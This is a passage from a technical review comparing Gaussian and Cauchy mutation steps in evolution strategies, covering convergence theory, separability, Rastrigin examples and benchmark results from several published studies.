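With Gaussian steps the question doesn't arise, because the Gaussian is the only distribution that has independent coordinates and also favours no direction. Its density for two coordinates is proportional to $e^{-a^2/2}e^{-b^2/2} = e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. The coordinate-wise Cauchy density is proportional to

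$$\frac{1}{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)},$$

which does depend on the direction. The points $(10, 0)$ and $(7.07, 7.07)$ are both at distance 10, but the density is 26 times higher at the first. At distance 100, the corresponding ratio is about 2,500. De Nobel, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Mutations*, found the same pattern when they plotted the angles of 100,000 two-dimensional samples from each of six distributions. The Cauchy samples were especially concentrated along the axes.

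### A few coordinates dominate the step

In 2,700 dimensions, a few entries account for almost all of the squared length of a typical coordinate-wise step. By the table above, an average step has about 17 entries larger than 100, including about 2 larger than 1,000. The remaining 2,683 or so add about 169,000 to the squared length on average. The total is typically about 10 million, so the 17 large entries account for roughly 98% of it.

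The largest entry of a Cauchy step accounts for 63% of its squared length on average, and this share hardly depends on $d$ once $d$ is large. In a Gaussian step with 2,700 coordinates, the largest entry is typically about 3.7 and accounts for 0.5%. A Cauchy step with a 63% share is about 37 degrees from the nearest axis, whereas the Gaussian step is about 86 degrees from its nearest axis and so almost perpendicular to all of them.

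The steps are also far longer for the same $\sigma$. A Gaussian step with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$. For coordinate-wise Cauchy steps, de Nobel and colleagues measured a median length of about $1.18d$. The reason is that the largest of $d$ Cauchy draws grows in proportion to $d$, and this one entry largely determines the length. For large $d$, the length is distributed approximately as

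$$\|X\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{d}{|N|},$$

where $N$ is a standard Gaussian number. The median of $|N|$ is 0.674, which gives $1.18d$. Rudolph gives this limit without the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which would put the median at $1.48d$, so the measurement supports the corrected form. The omission alters constants in his analysis of coordinate-wise steps but not how the cost grows with $d$.

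| Steps with $\sigma = 1$, $d = 2{,}700$ | Median length | Typical share of the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 52 | 0.5% |
| Spherical Cauchy | 77 | 0.5% |
| Coordinate-wise Cauchy | about 3,200 | 63% |

Replacing Gaussian draws with coordinate-wise Cauchy draws at the same initial $\sigma$ makes the first steps about 60 times as long. The damped one-fifth rule corrects this only slowly.

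### What the heavy tail costs near an optimum

Rudolph asked how much the choice of distribution affects the final approach to a minimum. He studied the (1+1)-ES on the sphere function and assumed, as in the Gaussian derivation above, that $\sigma$ is always ideal for the current distance $R$. Let $V$ be the offspring's squared distance from the optimum divided by the parent's. If $V$ exceeds 1, the parent stays, so each evaluation multiplies the squared distance by $\min(V, 1)$. For any spherical distribution, the average of this factor depends only on $d$ and $\sigma/R$. Rudolph derived the density of $V$, integrated to get the average, and found the $\sigma/R$ that minimizes it.

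In three dimensions the density has a simple closed form. The best factor is 0.910 for spherical Cauchy steps and 0.870 for Gaussian ones, so reducing the squared distance tenfold takes about 24 evaluations instead of 16. He also calculated the factor for Student's $t$-distributions, which include the Cauchy (one degree of freedom) and approach the Gaussian as the degrees of freedom increase. The same tenfold reduction takes about 20 evaluations with two degrees of freedom, 19 with three and 17 with ten.

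For large $d$, the best expected reduction per evaluation is $0.276/d$ with spherical Cauchy steps and $0.405/d$ with Gaussian ones. The number of evaluations needed therefore grows linearly with $d$ in both cases, but the Cauchy search needs about 47% more. At $d = 2{,}700$, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes about 23,000 evaluations with Cauchy steps and 15,000 with Gaussian ones.

Rudolph couldn't find the limiting density for the Cauchy case and obtained 0.276 by numerical integration, but the value has a simple explanation. A spherical Cauchy step is a Gaussian step with its step size multiplied by a random factor, $1/|S|$. Its progress is therefore an average of the Gaussian progress function $g(s)$ over many step sizes, some too long and some too short. This average can't exceed the maximum of $g$, 0.405, so spherical Cauchy steps can't outperform well-adjusted Gaussian steps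 on the sphere.

The same mixture makes the search less sensitive to a badly chosen $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is ten times too large, the Gaussian search practically stops, while the spherical Cauchy search keeps about 5% of its best speed. If $\sigma$ is ten times too small, the Cauchy search is faster, with an expected reduction of about $0.11/d$ compared with $0.09/d$ for the Gaussian search.

### Why coordinate-wise steps converge more slowly still

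In the earlier expansion of the offspring's squared distance, only the term $2\sigma\, m\cdot X$ can reduce the distance, while $\sigma^2\|X\|^2$ always increases it. Under coordinate-wise sampling, $m \cdot X$ has the same distribution as a single Cauchy variable times $\|m\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the parent's coordinates. This sum lies between $R$, when all the remaining error is in one coordinate, and $\sqrt d\,R$, when every coordinate is equally far off.

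Rudolph chose $\sigma$ so that the helpful and harmful terms stay comparable as $d$ grows. This also keeps the success probability roughly constant, as the one-fifth rule does. The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude.

| | Spherical Cauchy | Coordinate-wise Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of $m\cdot X$ | $R$ | $\|m\|_1$ |
| Typical size of $\|X\|^2$ | $d$ | $d^2$ |
| Step size that balances them | $R/d$ | $\|m\|_1/d^2$ |
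| Relative progress per evaluation | $1/d$ | $\|m\|_1^2/(R^2d^2)$, between $1/d^2$ and $1/d$ |

Coordinate-wise Cauchy sampling does badly when a single coordinate accounts for nearly all the error. Each step puts most of its length into a few random coordinates, and with 2,700 coordinates, these are almost always the wrong ones. To succeed one time in five, the search has to make $\sigma$ so small that a long move in a wrong coordinate adds little error, which also makes the typical move in the right coordinate tiny.

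Rudolph checked the prediction by running each version 100 times and counting the evaluations needed to reduce the squared distance by 50 orders of magnitude. The count grew linearly with $d$ for Gaussian and spherical Cauchy steps and quadratically for coordinate-wise Cauchy steps. All runs started with every coordinate equal to 1,000, the most favourable position for coordinate-wise steps, where the formula predicts progress of order $1/d$. The quadratic growth suggests that the search doesn't stay in positions this favourable. This is plausible, because heavy-tailed steps reduce large and moderate coordinates at roughly the same absolute speed, so the smaller ones get close to zero first and the remaining error is concentrated in the few largest.

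Drawing each coordinate independently doesn't by itself cause the slowdown. Rudolph found in *Asymptotical Convergence Rates of Simple Evolutionary Algorithms under Factorizing Mutation Distributions* that when $d$ is large, steps with independent coordinates and a finite fourth moment give almost the same convergence speed as Gaussian steps. The Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, is one example. With such distributions, the contributions of many coordinates average out, so the direction and length of a step behave much as they do under a Gaussian. The result doesn't cover Cauchy draws, because their contributions don't average out.

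In a more recent experiment, De Nobel and colleagues ran the (1+1)-ES with the damped one-fifth rule on the sphere in 2, 10 and 50 dimensions. The algorithm was slower with coordinate-wise Cauchy steps than with the five alternatives. The gap grew with dimension but stayed fairly small. They first rescaled every step vector to the same length, so that only the directions differed, and the slowdown disappeared. They then kept the original lengths but gave each step a random direction, and the slowdown returned. They concluded that the step lengths caused the slowdown and that the bias toward the coordinate axes had little effect.

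This is hard to reconcile with Rudolph's quadratic slowdown. For large $d$, a coordinate-wise step with its direction randomised is nearly a spherical Cauchy step with a larger $\sigma$, and his analysis predicts only a constant-factor slowdown for spherical steps. The bias toward the axes should therefore matter as well. Its effect may appear only in more than 50 dimensions or in longer runs, since these runs covered about 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50. An attack on a full-size image has far more dimensions but stops long before it converges, so neither experiment closely matches it.

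Slow local convergence may matter less on functions with many local minima. Rudolph suggests that it could even be an advantage, because a search that converges quickly is more easily trapped. But any benefit has to come from the long moves rather than the slowness itself, and for coordinate-wise steps it depends largely on whether the function is separable.

### Why infinite variance does little harm in the (1+1)-ES

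A heavy-tailed step can land very far from the optimum. The (1+1)-ES uses elitist selection, which replaces the parent only with a point that is no worse, so after such a step the parent stays where it is and the search has lost one evaluation. The loss is the same whether the step lands 10 units too far away or 10 million. In Rudolph's notation, $V$ has an infinite mean under spherical Cauchy sampling, but $\min(V,1)$ always lies between 0 and 1, so its mean is finite however heavy the tail.

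The step-size rule is also insensitive to extreme lengths. It depends only on whether a step succeeded, so a successful step of 1,000 units raises $\sigma$ by the same factor as one of 0.001 units. CMA-ES, by contrast, normally adjusts its step size by comparing the length of its recent path with the length expected under a Gaussian. De Nobel and colleagues had to replace that expected length with $1.18d$ to use Cauchy draws in CMA-ES.

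Many evolution strategies discard the parent and move to an average of the better offspring. One extreme offspring in that average can move the search far away, because averaging doesn't dampen Cauchy draws as it does Gaussian ones. The severity depends on which offspring are averaged. Rudolph proved that among three or more offspring made with spherical Cauchy steps, the expected squared distance from the optimum is infinite only for the two worst. A strategy that excludes those two avoids infinite expectations, but it can still move a long way in the wrong direction. In tests by de Nobel and colleagues, Cauchy steps badly hurt the performance of a strategy that averaged its offspring and discarded the parents, and they hurt the usual CMA-ES much more than an elitist version.

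Averaging also loses much of the benefit of a good jump. Suppose one of ten offspring lands in a much better valley 1,000 units away while the other nine stay near the parent. An equal average moves the search only about 100 units, probably not far enough to leave the old valley. The (1+1)-ES would move straight to the better point. For this reason, Wierstra and colleagues call a (1+1) hill-climber the most attractive choice for heavy-tailed steps.

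Elitist selection limits the damage from a bad step, but it doesn't make good steps more likely. *How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions* studies related methods that repeatedly fit a distribution to their best samples. Its theory indicates that small steps are always more likely than large ones to move the search distribution towards the global optimum. This result concerns only the chance of improvement, so a rare long step can still be worthwhile if it gains enough.

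### From simulated annealing to evolution strategies

Cauchy steps came to evolution strategies from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse point, but less often as the run goes on. Szu and Hartley introduced a version with Cauchy steps in *Nonconvex optimization by fast simulated annealing* (1987). According to Rudolph, they used the spherical distribution, and Ingber considered the coordinate-wise one for annealing in 1989 but abandoned it for theoretical reasons.

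Two groups then applied the idea to evolutionary search in 1996. Kappler analysed a (1+1) algorithm with a fixed step-size parameter on functions of one or two variables. Yao and Liu quote her conclusion that Cauchy steps are faster and more robust in one dimension, and her warning that this doesn't easily carry over to more dimensions. The warning matters because in one dimension there is no direction to choose, and the spherical and coordinate-wise versions are identical.

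Yao and Liu were inspired by Szu and Hartley's annealing method but drew each coordinate of a step separately. They first used these steps in evolutionary programming, a related population-based method, and a year later in evolution strategies. They left everything else unchanged, including the rule for adapting the step sizes, so that any difference in performance would come from the Cauchy draws. As Rudolph noted, Kappler's theory concerned spherical steps, so it can't explain the results of these early experiments, which used coordinate-wise steps.

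## Why large steps help when the objective is separable

The usual argument for coordinate-wise Cauchy steps is that they exploit separability. Tinós and Yang write in *Self-Adaptation of Mutation Distribution in Evolutionary Algorithms* that most of the large steps fall close to a coordinate axis, which suits separable functions.

Take a sum of one-variable functions, and suppose the search has found the best value of every variable except one. It now needs a long move in that coordinate and very little movement in the others, where any change makes the total worse. A coordinate-wise Cauchy step often has one large entry and much smaller ones elsewhere. The entries of a Gaussian step are similar in size, so a step long enough to correct the bad coordinate also moves the others away from their best values. Because the function is separable, later changes in the other coordinates can't undo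 a correction.

### A jump between two wells

The Rastrigin function shows how large the difference can be. (The probabilities in this example, and the others calculated below, are our own estimates, not published results.) In ten dimensions the function is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \left(x_j^2 - 10\cos(2\pi x_j) + 10\right).$$

Along each coordinate, the objective has a well near every whole number. The deepest is at 0, where the coordinate contributes nothing to the total. The next has its minimum at 0.995, where the coordinate contributes 0.995, and the ridge between them rises to about 20.

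Suppose the parent's first coordinate is 0.995 and the other nine are 0, so that $f = 0.995$. The parent is at the bottom of its well, and only the well at the origin is deeper. Near the origin, $f(x)$ is approximately $(1 + 20\pi^2)\|x\|^2$, or $198.4\,\|x\|^2$. An offspring is therefore better than the parent only if it lands within $\sqrt{0.995/198.4} = 0.071$ of the origin.

For Gaussian steps, the chance of hitting this ball is about its volume times the probability density at its centre. The volume in ten dimensions is $\frac{\pi^5}{120} \times 0.0708^{10} = 8.1 \times 10^{-12}$. The density is

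$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-5}\, e^{-0.995^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

which is largest at $\sigma = 0.315$, where it equals 0.072. The best possible chance is therefore about $6 \times 10^{-13}$ per try, or roughly $10^{-12}$.

For coordinate-wise Cauchy steps with $\sigma = 0.01$, the chance is a product of three factors:

- **The nine good coordinates stay close to 0.** Their combined move has to be shorter than 0.071, or 7.1 times $\sigma$. The earlier approximation for the length of a Cauchy step gives a chance of 0.31, and a correction for the small number of coordinates raises it to 0.33.
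- **The first coordinate lands in a window around 0.** The window is 0.142 wide if the other nine don't move at all, and narrower if they do. Its average width is 0.097.
- **The density of a move of that length.** This is $0.01 / (\pi(0.01^2 + 0.995^2)) = 0.0032$.

The product is $0.33 \times 0.097 \times 0.0032 = 1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, about 170 million times the Gaussian chance. This doesn't require a lucky choice of $\sigma$, since the chance stays between $4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for any $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.01.

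The gap widens with the dimension $d$. Each additional coordinate makes the best Gaussian chance about 14 times smaller, while the best Cauchy chance falls only in proportion to $1/d$. In 20 dimensions, the best chance is about $10^{-24}$ with Gaussian sampling and about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with Cauchy sampling.

The search can also correct coordinates one at a time and keep each correction. If all ten coordinates were in the well near 1, each would have its own chance of about $10^{-4}$ per try of being corrected. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.01, correcting all ten would take about 29,000 tries, ignoring the time spent settling after each jump.

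However, the one-fifth rule changes $\sigma$ during the search. At the exact bottom of a well, almost every try fails, so the steps keep shrinking. With the doubling version of the rule and a starting $\sigma$ of 0.01, the total chance of escaping before the steps become negligible is about 0.15%. A search that is still settling into the well gets more tries because its small successes slow the shrinking. But a search that has settled will probably stay there, even with Cauchy steps.

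Spherical Cauchy steps can't do better than the best Gaussian here, as on the sphere function. Their best chance of hitting the ball is about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$, a quarter of the best Gaussian's.

### Turning the axes

If two of the ten axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the step from the parent to the best well runs diagonally between them. The wells keep their depths and distances, and the chance of reaching the best well with a Gaussian step stays the same, because Gaussian steps are equally likely in every direction. But the search has to move 0.70 in each of two coordinates at once. When each coordinate is sampled independently, both long moves are rare and their probabilities multiply.

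The table gives the highest chance over all values of $\sigma$ as the same step of length 0.995 is spread evenly over more coordinates.

| Coordinates sharing the step | Move needed in each | Best chance with coordinate-wise Cauchy | Multiple of the best Gaussian chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 200 million |
| 2 | 0.70 | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 240,000 |
| 3 | 0.57 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 900 |
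| 4 | 0.50 | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 9 |
| 5 | 0.44 | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.31 | $9 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.015 |

A random rotation mixes all ten axes unevenly and typically leaves a chance of around $10^{-13}$. This is somewhat worse than the Gaussian's chance, and both are too small to be useful in practice.

*When Do Heavy-Tail Distributions Help?* (Hansen, Gemperle and colleagues, 2006) tests the common belief that heavy tails make it easier to search functions with many minima. It analyses how the probability of sampling a better point depends on step length and the number of dimensions. With spherical Cauchy steps, this probability falls quickly as the steps get longer, even in a moderate number of dimensions. Coordinate-wise steps still have a large probability of moving far along the axes.

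Their experiments on the Rastrigin function gave the same result. Coordinate-wise Cauchy steps did exceptionally well on the plain version, but the advantage over Gaussian steps became negligible when the function was rotated or when the Cauchy steps were spherical. Rotation leaves the wells unchanged and spherical sampling keeps the heavy tail, so the advantage must come from the match between the steps and the axes, not from the heavy tail alone.

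Tinós and Yang also found little difference between spherical Cauchy and Gaussian steps on this function. They used evolutionary programming with 100 points in ten dimensions and averaged the final values of 30 runs. On the plain version, the averages were 8.4 with Gaussian steps and 8.8 with spherical Cauchy steps. On the rotated version, they were 13.6 and 12.6. They report no significance test comparing the two distributions. Neither came close to the minimum of 0.

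The geometry of random directions explains why spherical steps do so badly. Suppose the search takes a step of length $r$ in a uniformly random direction from a point at distance $R$ from the optimum. The step ends closer to the optimum only if the cosine of its angle to the right direction is more than $r/(2R)$. The share of directions that meet this condition is at most

$$e^{-d r^2/(8R^2)}.$$

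*How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions* uses this argument to explain why large steps fail. It prints the exponent with $d^2$ in place of $d$, which can't be right, because for $d = 10$ and $r = R$ the printed bound is about 4 in a million, but the true share is 5.9%. The corrected bound still falls exponentially with dimension, and for $r = R$ in 1,000 dimensions it is below $10^{-54}$. It holds however heavy the tail of the step length is, but it assumes a uniformly random direction, so it doesn't apply to coordinate-wise steps.

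### When heavy tails help without separability

There is evidence that large steps can also help when the objective is not separable. Schaul, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber (2011), in *High Dimensions and Heavy Tails for Natural Evolution Strategies*, compared spherical Cauchy and Gaussian steps in a (1+1) search that also learns the shape of its distribution. Their test function divides the space into unit cubes, each with a local optimum of random depth, and they rotated it so that no method could benefit from the axes. Over 250 runs, Cauchy steps found better optima on average. In four dimensions, the search typically ended in one of the best 6% of local optima with Cauchy steps, compared with the best 22% with Gaussian steps.

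This is consistent with the Rastrigin results because the better points are distributed differently in the two functions. In the worked example, the only points better than the parent lie in one small ball. In the random landscape, better optima lie in every direction and at every distance, so a long jump doesn't have to be aimed. Schaul and colleagues point out that the number of neighbouring cubes also grows exponentially with dimension, which makes it easier for even a fairly short jump to reach a better one.

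They also tested a two-dimensional function with a wide valley leading to a local optimum and a smaller, deeper valley containing the global optimum. On this function, the Cauchy search was less sensitive to the initial step size. In two dimensions, though, a random direction has a fair chance of pointing roughly the right way.

Heavy-tailed sampling can help even when the objective is not separable, if good solutions are plentiful or the dimension is low. If the region of better solutions is small and the dimension is high, long steps have to lie along the right axes to help.

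### Escaping a well and crossing a valley

People recommend coordinate-wise Cauchy steps for escaping local optima, but also because some coordinates may need much longer steps than others. The second reason can apply even to a function with a single minimum. Meunier and colleagues justify the method by saying that long steps are useful in some directions and moderate ones in others, which could refer to either reason.

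Consider a long, narrow valley in ten dimensions,

$$f(a, b_1, \dots, b_9) = a^2 + 10^6\,(b_1^2 + \dots + b_9^2),$$

with the parent at $a = 1$ and every $b_j = 0$. The search only has to reduce $a$, but the slightest sideways movement is expensive. With Gaussian steps, $\sigma$ has to be around $10^{-7}$, and even at the best value each try reduces $f$ by only about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ on average. With coordinate-wise Cauchy steps and $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, the average reduction is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or 400 times as much. Nearly all of it comes from rare steps that move $a$ a long way and leave the other coordinates almost still.

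Having all the error in a single coordinate was the worst case for coordinate-wise Cauchy steps on a round bowl. Here the Cauchy search makes faster progress than the Gaussian search because the steep walls restrict the Gaussian search far more. As the walls get steeper, the Gaussian search's progress falls in inverse proportion to their curvature, while the Cauchy search's progress falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the curvature.

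Again, the one-fifth rule loses most of this advantage. At $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ only about one try in 10,000 succeeds, so the rule shrinks $\sigma$ to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, at which one try in five succeeds. The average reduction is then about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per try, only six times the best Gaussian figure. Progress in this valley is fastest when thousands of tries fail for each very good step.

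The published evidence on unequal scales mostly concerns methods that learn a separate scale for each coordinate. Schaul and colleagues compared one such method, SNES, with a version that learns a full matrix, using Gaussian steps for both. They tested the methods on standard functions with one minimum in 2 to 16 dimensions. SNES was faster on the separable functions. On a rotated, elongated bowl, it needed about 10,000 times as many evaluations as the full-matrix version in two dimensions and failed completely in higher dimensions. These results show that learning a separate scale for each coordinate helps on separable functions, but they aren't evidence for Cauchy steps, because Cauchy sampling doesn't learn which coordinates need long moves.

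Hansen and colleagues' results on the Rastrigin function therefore support using coordinate-wise Cauchy steps to escape local optima, provided that the function is separable. For unequal scales, the argument for these steps relies on calculations like the one above, which predict a much smaller benefit once the one-fifth rule sets the step size.

### How much interaction the advantage survives

Few real problems are exactly separable, so it matters how quickly the advantage disappears as the coordinates begin to interact. In the Rastrigin example, a jump along a single axis still works if the axis is slightly off. A jump of about the right length, tilted by an angle $\theta$, misses the origin by at least $0.995 \sin\theta$, so it can land in the ball of radius 0.071 only if $\theta$ is below about 4 degrees. The tolerance depends on the target's width relative to the jump's length, so a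 broad region of good solutions would allow much more interaction than these narrow wells do.

Interaction can also be strong but confined to small groups of coordinates. If the function is a sum over pairs of variables, correcting one pair takes long moves in at most two coordinates, however many pairs there are. In the table above, coordinate-wise Cauchy steps have a huge advantage for pairs and are still ahead when the step is spread evenly over four coordinates, but not over five. The exact crossover is specific to this example, and the method becomes impractical sooner, since the chance for three coordinates is $5 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one in two billion tries.

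Hansen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They conjectured that heavy tails help global optimisation only if the large variations take place mainly in a low-dimensional subspace that contains the better optima. *How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions* reports that their study covered (1+1) searches in up to 20 dimensions. Coordinate-wise Cauchy sampling meets the first condition because a few coordinates dominate every step, but whether it meets the second depends on the function. The random landscape of Schaul and colleagues suggests that heavy tails can help even when the two conditions are not both met, at least in low dimensions.

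Heavy tails can also help when many variables have to change together, if the heavy tail is in the number of variables changed. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) studies a (1+1) search over strings of $n$ bits. On its main test function, the search gets stuck at a point where it can improve only by flipping exactly the right $m$ bits in a single step. The usual method flips one bit on average. The paper's method draws the average number of flips from a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes steps that change many bits fairly common. For $m = 8$, this was at least 2,000 times faster at every string length tested, from 20 to 150. In coordinate-wise Cauchy sampling, the heavy tail is in how far each coordinate moves, which does little for a jump that needs eight coordinates to change at once.

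It is hard to tell from performance alone how separable a practical problem is. Schaul and colleagues used SNES to train small neural networks, with up to 1,120 weights, to balance two poles on a moving cart. As the networks grew, SNES soon needed fewer evaluations than the full-matrix version, which they took as a sign that the task is close to separable. But faster adaptation could also explain the result, as it did for diagonal CMA-ES on the Rosenbrock function. A more direct test is to rotate the variables and run the same method again, which should remove any advantage that came from the original axes.

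## Experiments with Cauchy steps on test functions

The formula of a test function shows whether its variables interact and where its minimum lies. If coordinate-wise Cauchy steps work by exploiting separability, they should help on separable functions with many local minima and make little difference elsewhere. De Nobel and colleagues provide a broad test of this prediction. They ran four evolution strategies with each of six step distributions on the same 24 functions.

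### Six distributions on the BBOB functions

The functions come from BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), a standard collection in five groups. The functions in group 1 are separable. Those in groups 2 and 3 have a single minimum, and the more elongated ones are in group 3. Those in groups 4 and 5 have many local minima. In group 4 these follow an overall trend towards the best minimum, but in group 5 that trend is weak or absent. Each function comes in instances that put the optimum in different random places, so a method can't benefit from favouring a particular point. De Nobel and colleagues ran each combination once on each of 100 instances, in 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 dimensions.

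Besides the Gaussian and the Cauchy, the experiments included the uniform, Laplace, logistic and double Weibull distributions. The double Weibull has two peaks and almost never produces a value near zero. Each coordinate was drawn separately, and nearly all the settings were ones that other researchers had designed for Gaussian steps.

Those settings gave the Cauchy search a poor start. The (1+1)-ES began at the centre of a box from −5 to 5 with a step size of 2. In ten dimensions, about 88% of Gaussian first steps stay inside the box, but only 6% of Cauchy first steps do. De Nobel and colleagues gave any point outside the box an enormous penalty, mainly because a long jump out of the box could otherwise beat the intended optimum on a linear slope. Almost every Cauchy step therefore fails until the one-fifth rule has shortened the steps. This makes little difference in a long run, since about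 40 failures cut the step size tenfold in ten dimensions.

Their score measures how close a run's best value is to the true minimum, on a logarithmic scale from a gap of $10^8$ down to $10^{-8}$. A run within 1 of the minimum has covered half of this scale, and one within $10^{-4}$ has covered three quarters. They plotted the average fraction covered against the number of evaluations and took the area under the curve, so a fast start and a good final result both raise the score.

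On the sphere, the Cauchy version of the (1+1)-ES was the slowest of the six, but its lag disappeared when all steps had the same length. If a step has length 1 and its distribution treats all coordinates alike, with positive and negative values equally likely, its squared component towards the optimum averages exactly $1/d$, whether or not the steps favour the axes. This makes the disappearance of the lag less surprising.

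Across all 24 functions in ten dimensions, the six versions of the (1+1)-ES had almost identical scores, with the Cauchy version slightly ahead. The Cauchy version converged more slowly but got closer to the minimum on some functions where the others became stuck. De Nobel and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to functions with many local minima, and name two variants of the Rastrigin function, both in the separable group.

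Group 1 was also the only group in which the Cauchy version of the (1+1)-ES beat all five alternatives. In the other four groups, Cauchy sampling did no particular harm. Group 4 includes a rotated Rastrigin function, so the suite contains separable and non-separable versions of much the same landscape, and the (1+1)-ES benefited from Cauchy steps only in group 1, the separable group. This fits the earlier experiments by Hansen and colleagues, who rotated the function themselves. But group 1 has only five functions, and one of them is the sphere, where Cauchy steps hurt performance. The evidence that they help the (1+1)-ES therefore comes largely from two closely related functions.

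### A gain that separability doesn't explain

Cauchy steps lowered the overall scores of the other three strategies. The drop was smallest for the elitist version of CMA-ES, in which parents compete with their offspring.

On group 5, however, both versions of CMA-ES did better with Cauchy steps than with any alternative, and the elitist version's score was about 24% higher. For example, a rise from 0.50 to 0.62 would mean that the gap to the minimum was about 80 times smaller, averaged over the run on a logarithmic scale. The functions in this group are not separable, so the gain doesn't follow from the usual argument for coordinate-wise Cauchy steps.

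One possible reason is that CMA-ES multiplies the Cauchy draws by a matrix that it learns during the run. A single very large draw then produces a long move along a direction that the matrix defines, which need not be a coordinate axis. This could make long moves useful on a function whose important directions are diagonal.

The lack of an overall trend probably matters too. Good minima in such a landscape may lie in many directions, as they do in the random landscape that Schaul and colleagues tested, so the exact direction of a long jump is less important. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the (1+1)-ES had no comparable gain on group 5.

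De Nobel and colleagues also ran the standard CMA-ES without restarts. Users often restart CMA-ES when it gets stuck, which is another way to reach a distant minimum, so the experiment doesn't show whether Cauchy steps would still help if the Gaussian version could restart. Some indirect evidence suggests they might not. *How effective is Cauchy-EDA in high dimensions* cites a comparison in up to 40 dimensions in which a restarting, Gaussian version of CMA-ES beat a simpler Cauchy-based method under all the conditions tested, but the two methods differed in more than their step distribution.

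### The early successes of Cauchy steps

The experiments that made Cauchy steps popular gave much more favourable results for them. Yao and Liu compared a "fast" evolution strategy, which used Cauchy steps, with a classical Gaussian one on 23 functions. Both strategies kept 30 parents, produced 200 offspring per generation, and adapted a separate step size for every variable. Thirteen of the functions had 30 variables and the rest had at most six. They ran each strategy 50 times per function, from the same starting populations.

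The table gives average final values for ten of the functions. All except the last have 30 variables.

| Function | Separable? | Gaussian | Cauchy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | yes | 0.000034 | 0.00025 | 0 |
| Rosenbrock | no | 6.69 | 33.28 | 0 |
| Step function | yes | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | yes | −7,550 | −12,556 | −12,569.5 |
| Rastrigin | yes | 70.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ackley | yes | 9.07 | 0.012 | 0 |
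| Griewank | not quite | 0.38 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Penalised function 1 | yes | 1.18 | 0.0000028 | 0 |
| Penalised function 2 | yes | 1.39 | 0.000047 | 0 |
| Shekel-5 (4 variables) | no | −6.96 | −5.54 | about −10 |

Cauchy steps won on all six functions with many local minima, from Schwefel 2.26 to the second penalised function. Five of these are separable. The sixth, Griewank's function, connects its variables through a product of 30 cosines, but this product is typically around a billionth far from the minimum, so the variables hardly interact until the search is close. Yao and Liu didn't rotate any of the six functions, so we can't tell from their results whether Cauchy steps are good at escaping local minima in general or only along the axes.

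Separability alone did not give Cauchy steps an advantage, since they did worse on the sphere function, which is separable. They did well on the step function, which is also separable but consists of flat terraces. A small step there usually lands on the same terrace, while a long step in one variable can reach a lower one.

Yao and Liu concluded that Cauchy steps were better on most of the 23 functions, but their own significance tests show 11 wins, 6 losses and 6 functions without a clear difference. The losses include two of the three Shekel functions, which have a few deep, narrow minima in a nearly flat landscape. Yao and Liu attribute these losses to the small search range, which puts some starting points close to the optimum, where long jumps no longer help.

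The location of the optimum is another possible source of bias. Many of the functions have their minimum at the origin, in the middle of the region containing the starting points. This placement would favour a method that averages its points or shrinks them towards zero. It probably made little difference to the main comparison, because both versions add symmetric random steps to their parents, which introduces no bias towards the origin.

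A larger concern is that both versions started with a step size of 3. In 30 dimensions, a typical Cauchy step is then more than six times as long as a Gaussian one. On Schwefel 2.26, the best value of each variable is about 421, and the nearest other local minimum is at about 204. Initially, a Gaussian step between them would have to be 72 standard deviations long. The strategy can enlarge its step sizes during a run, but part of the Cauchy advantage on this function may come from starting the Gaussian search with steps that were far too short.

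Yao and Liu tried three settings of the scale parameter, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, on Ackley's function. The Cauchy averages ranged from 0.006 to 0.42, far better than the Gaussian averages of 7.6 to 9.7. But even at the smallest setting, a typical Cauchy step is about three times as long as a standard Gaussian one.

### What recombination changed

The Cauchy advantage disappeared when Yao and Liu added recombination, which builds each offspring from several parents. In the common scheme they used, an offspring takes each variable from one parent or another and averages the parents' step sizes. The Gaussian version did better on all three functions they tested, which they considered representative. On Ackley's function, recombination lowered the Gaussian version's average result from 8.50 to 0.0034 but raised the Cauchy version's from 0.010 to 4.64. Without the averaging of step sizes, the Cauchy version's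 average fell to 0.0083, which was still worse than the Gaussian version's.

Yao and Liu's explanation is that recombination already produces large moves, so adding Cauchy steps makes them too large. Separability may be another reason. On a separable function, an offspring that inherits a good value for one variable from one parent and a good value for a second variable from another keeps the full benefit of both. Recombination of this kind exploits the same property as coordinate-wise Cauchy steps, so a Gaussian search that uses it benefits less from long jumps in a single coordinate.

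The (1+1)-ES has only one parent, so it can't use recombination. Yao and Liu's recombination results are therefore not evidence against using Cauchy steps in that algorithm. They show that an advantage over a plain Gaussian search can disappear when the Gaussian search gets another way to exploit the function.

Yao and Liu had obtained similar results a year earlier with fast evolutionary programming, which selects its survivors differently. The outcome differed on only four of the 23 functions, so the selection scheme doesn't seem to have produced the main pattern. Later, Yao and colleagues mixed Cauchy and Gaussian steps in one algorithm, which did at least as well on most functions as the better of the two pure versions. This suggests that an algorithm can make occasional long jumps without slow local convergence.

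### Long jumps in a random landscape

Schaul and colleagues tested spherical Cauchy steps, which have a heavy tail but favour no axis. Their (1+1) search found better minima with these steps on a rotated function made of unit cubes of random depth.

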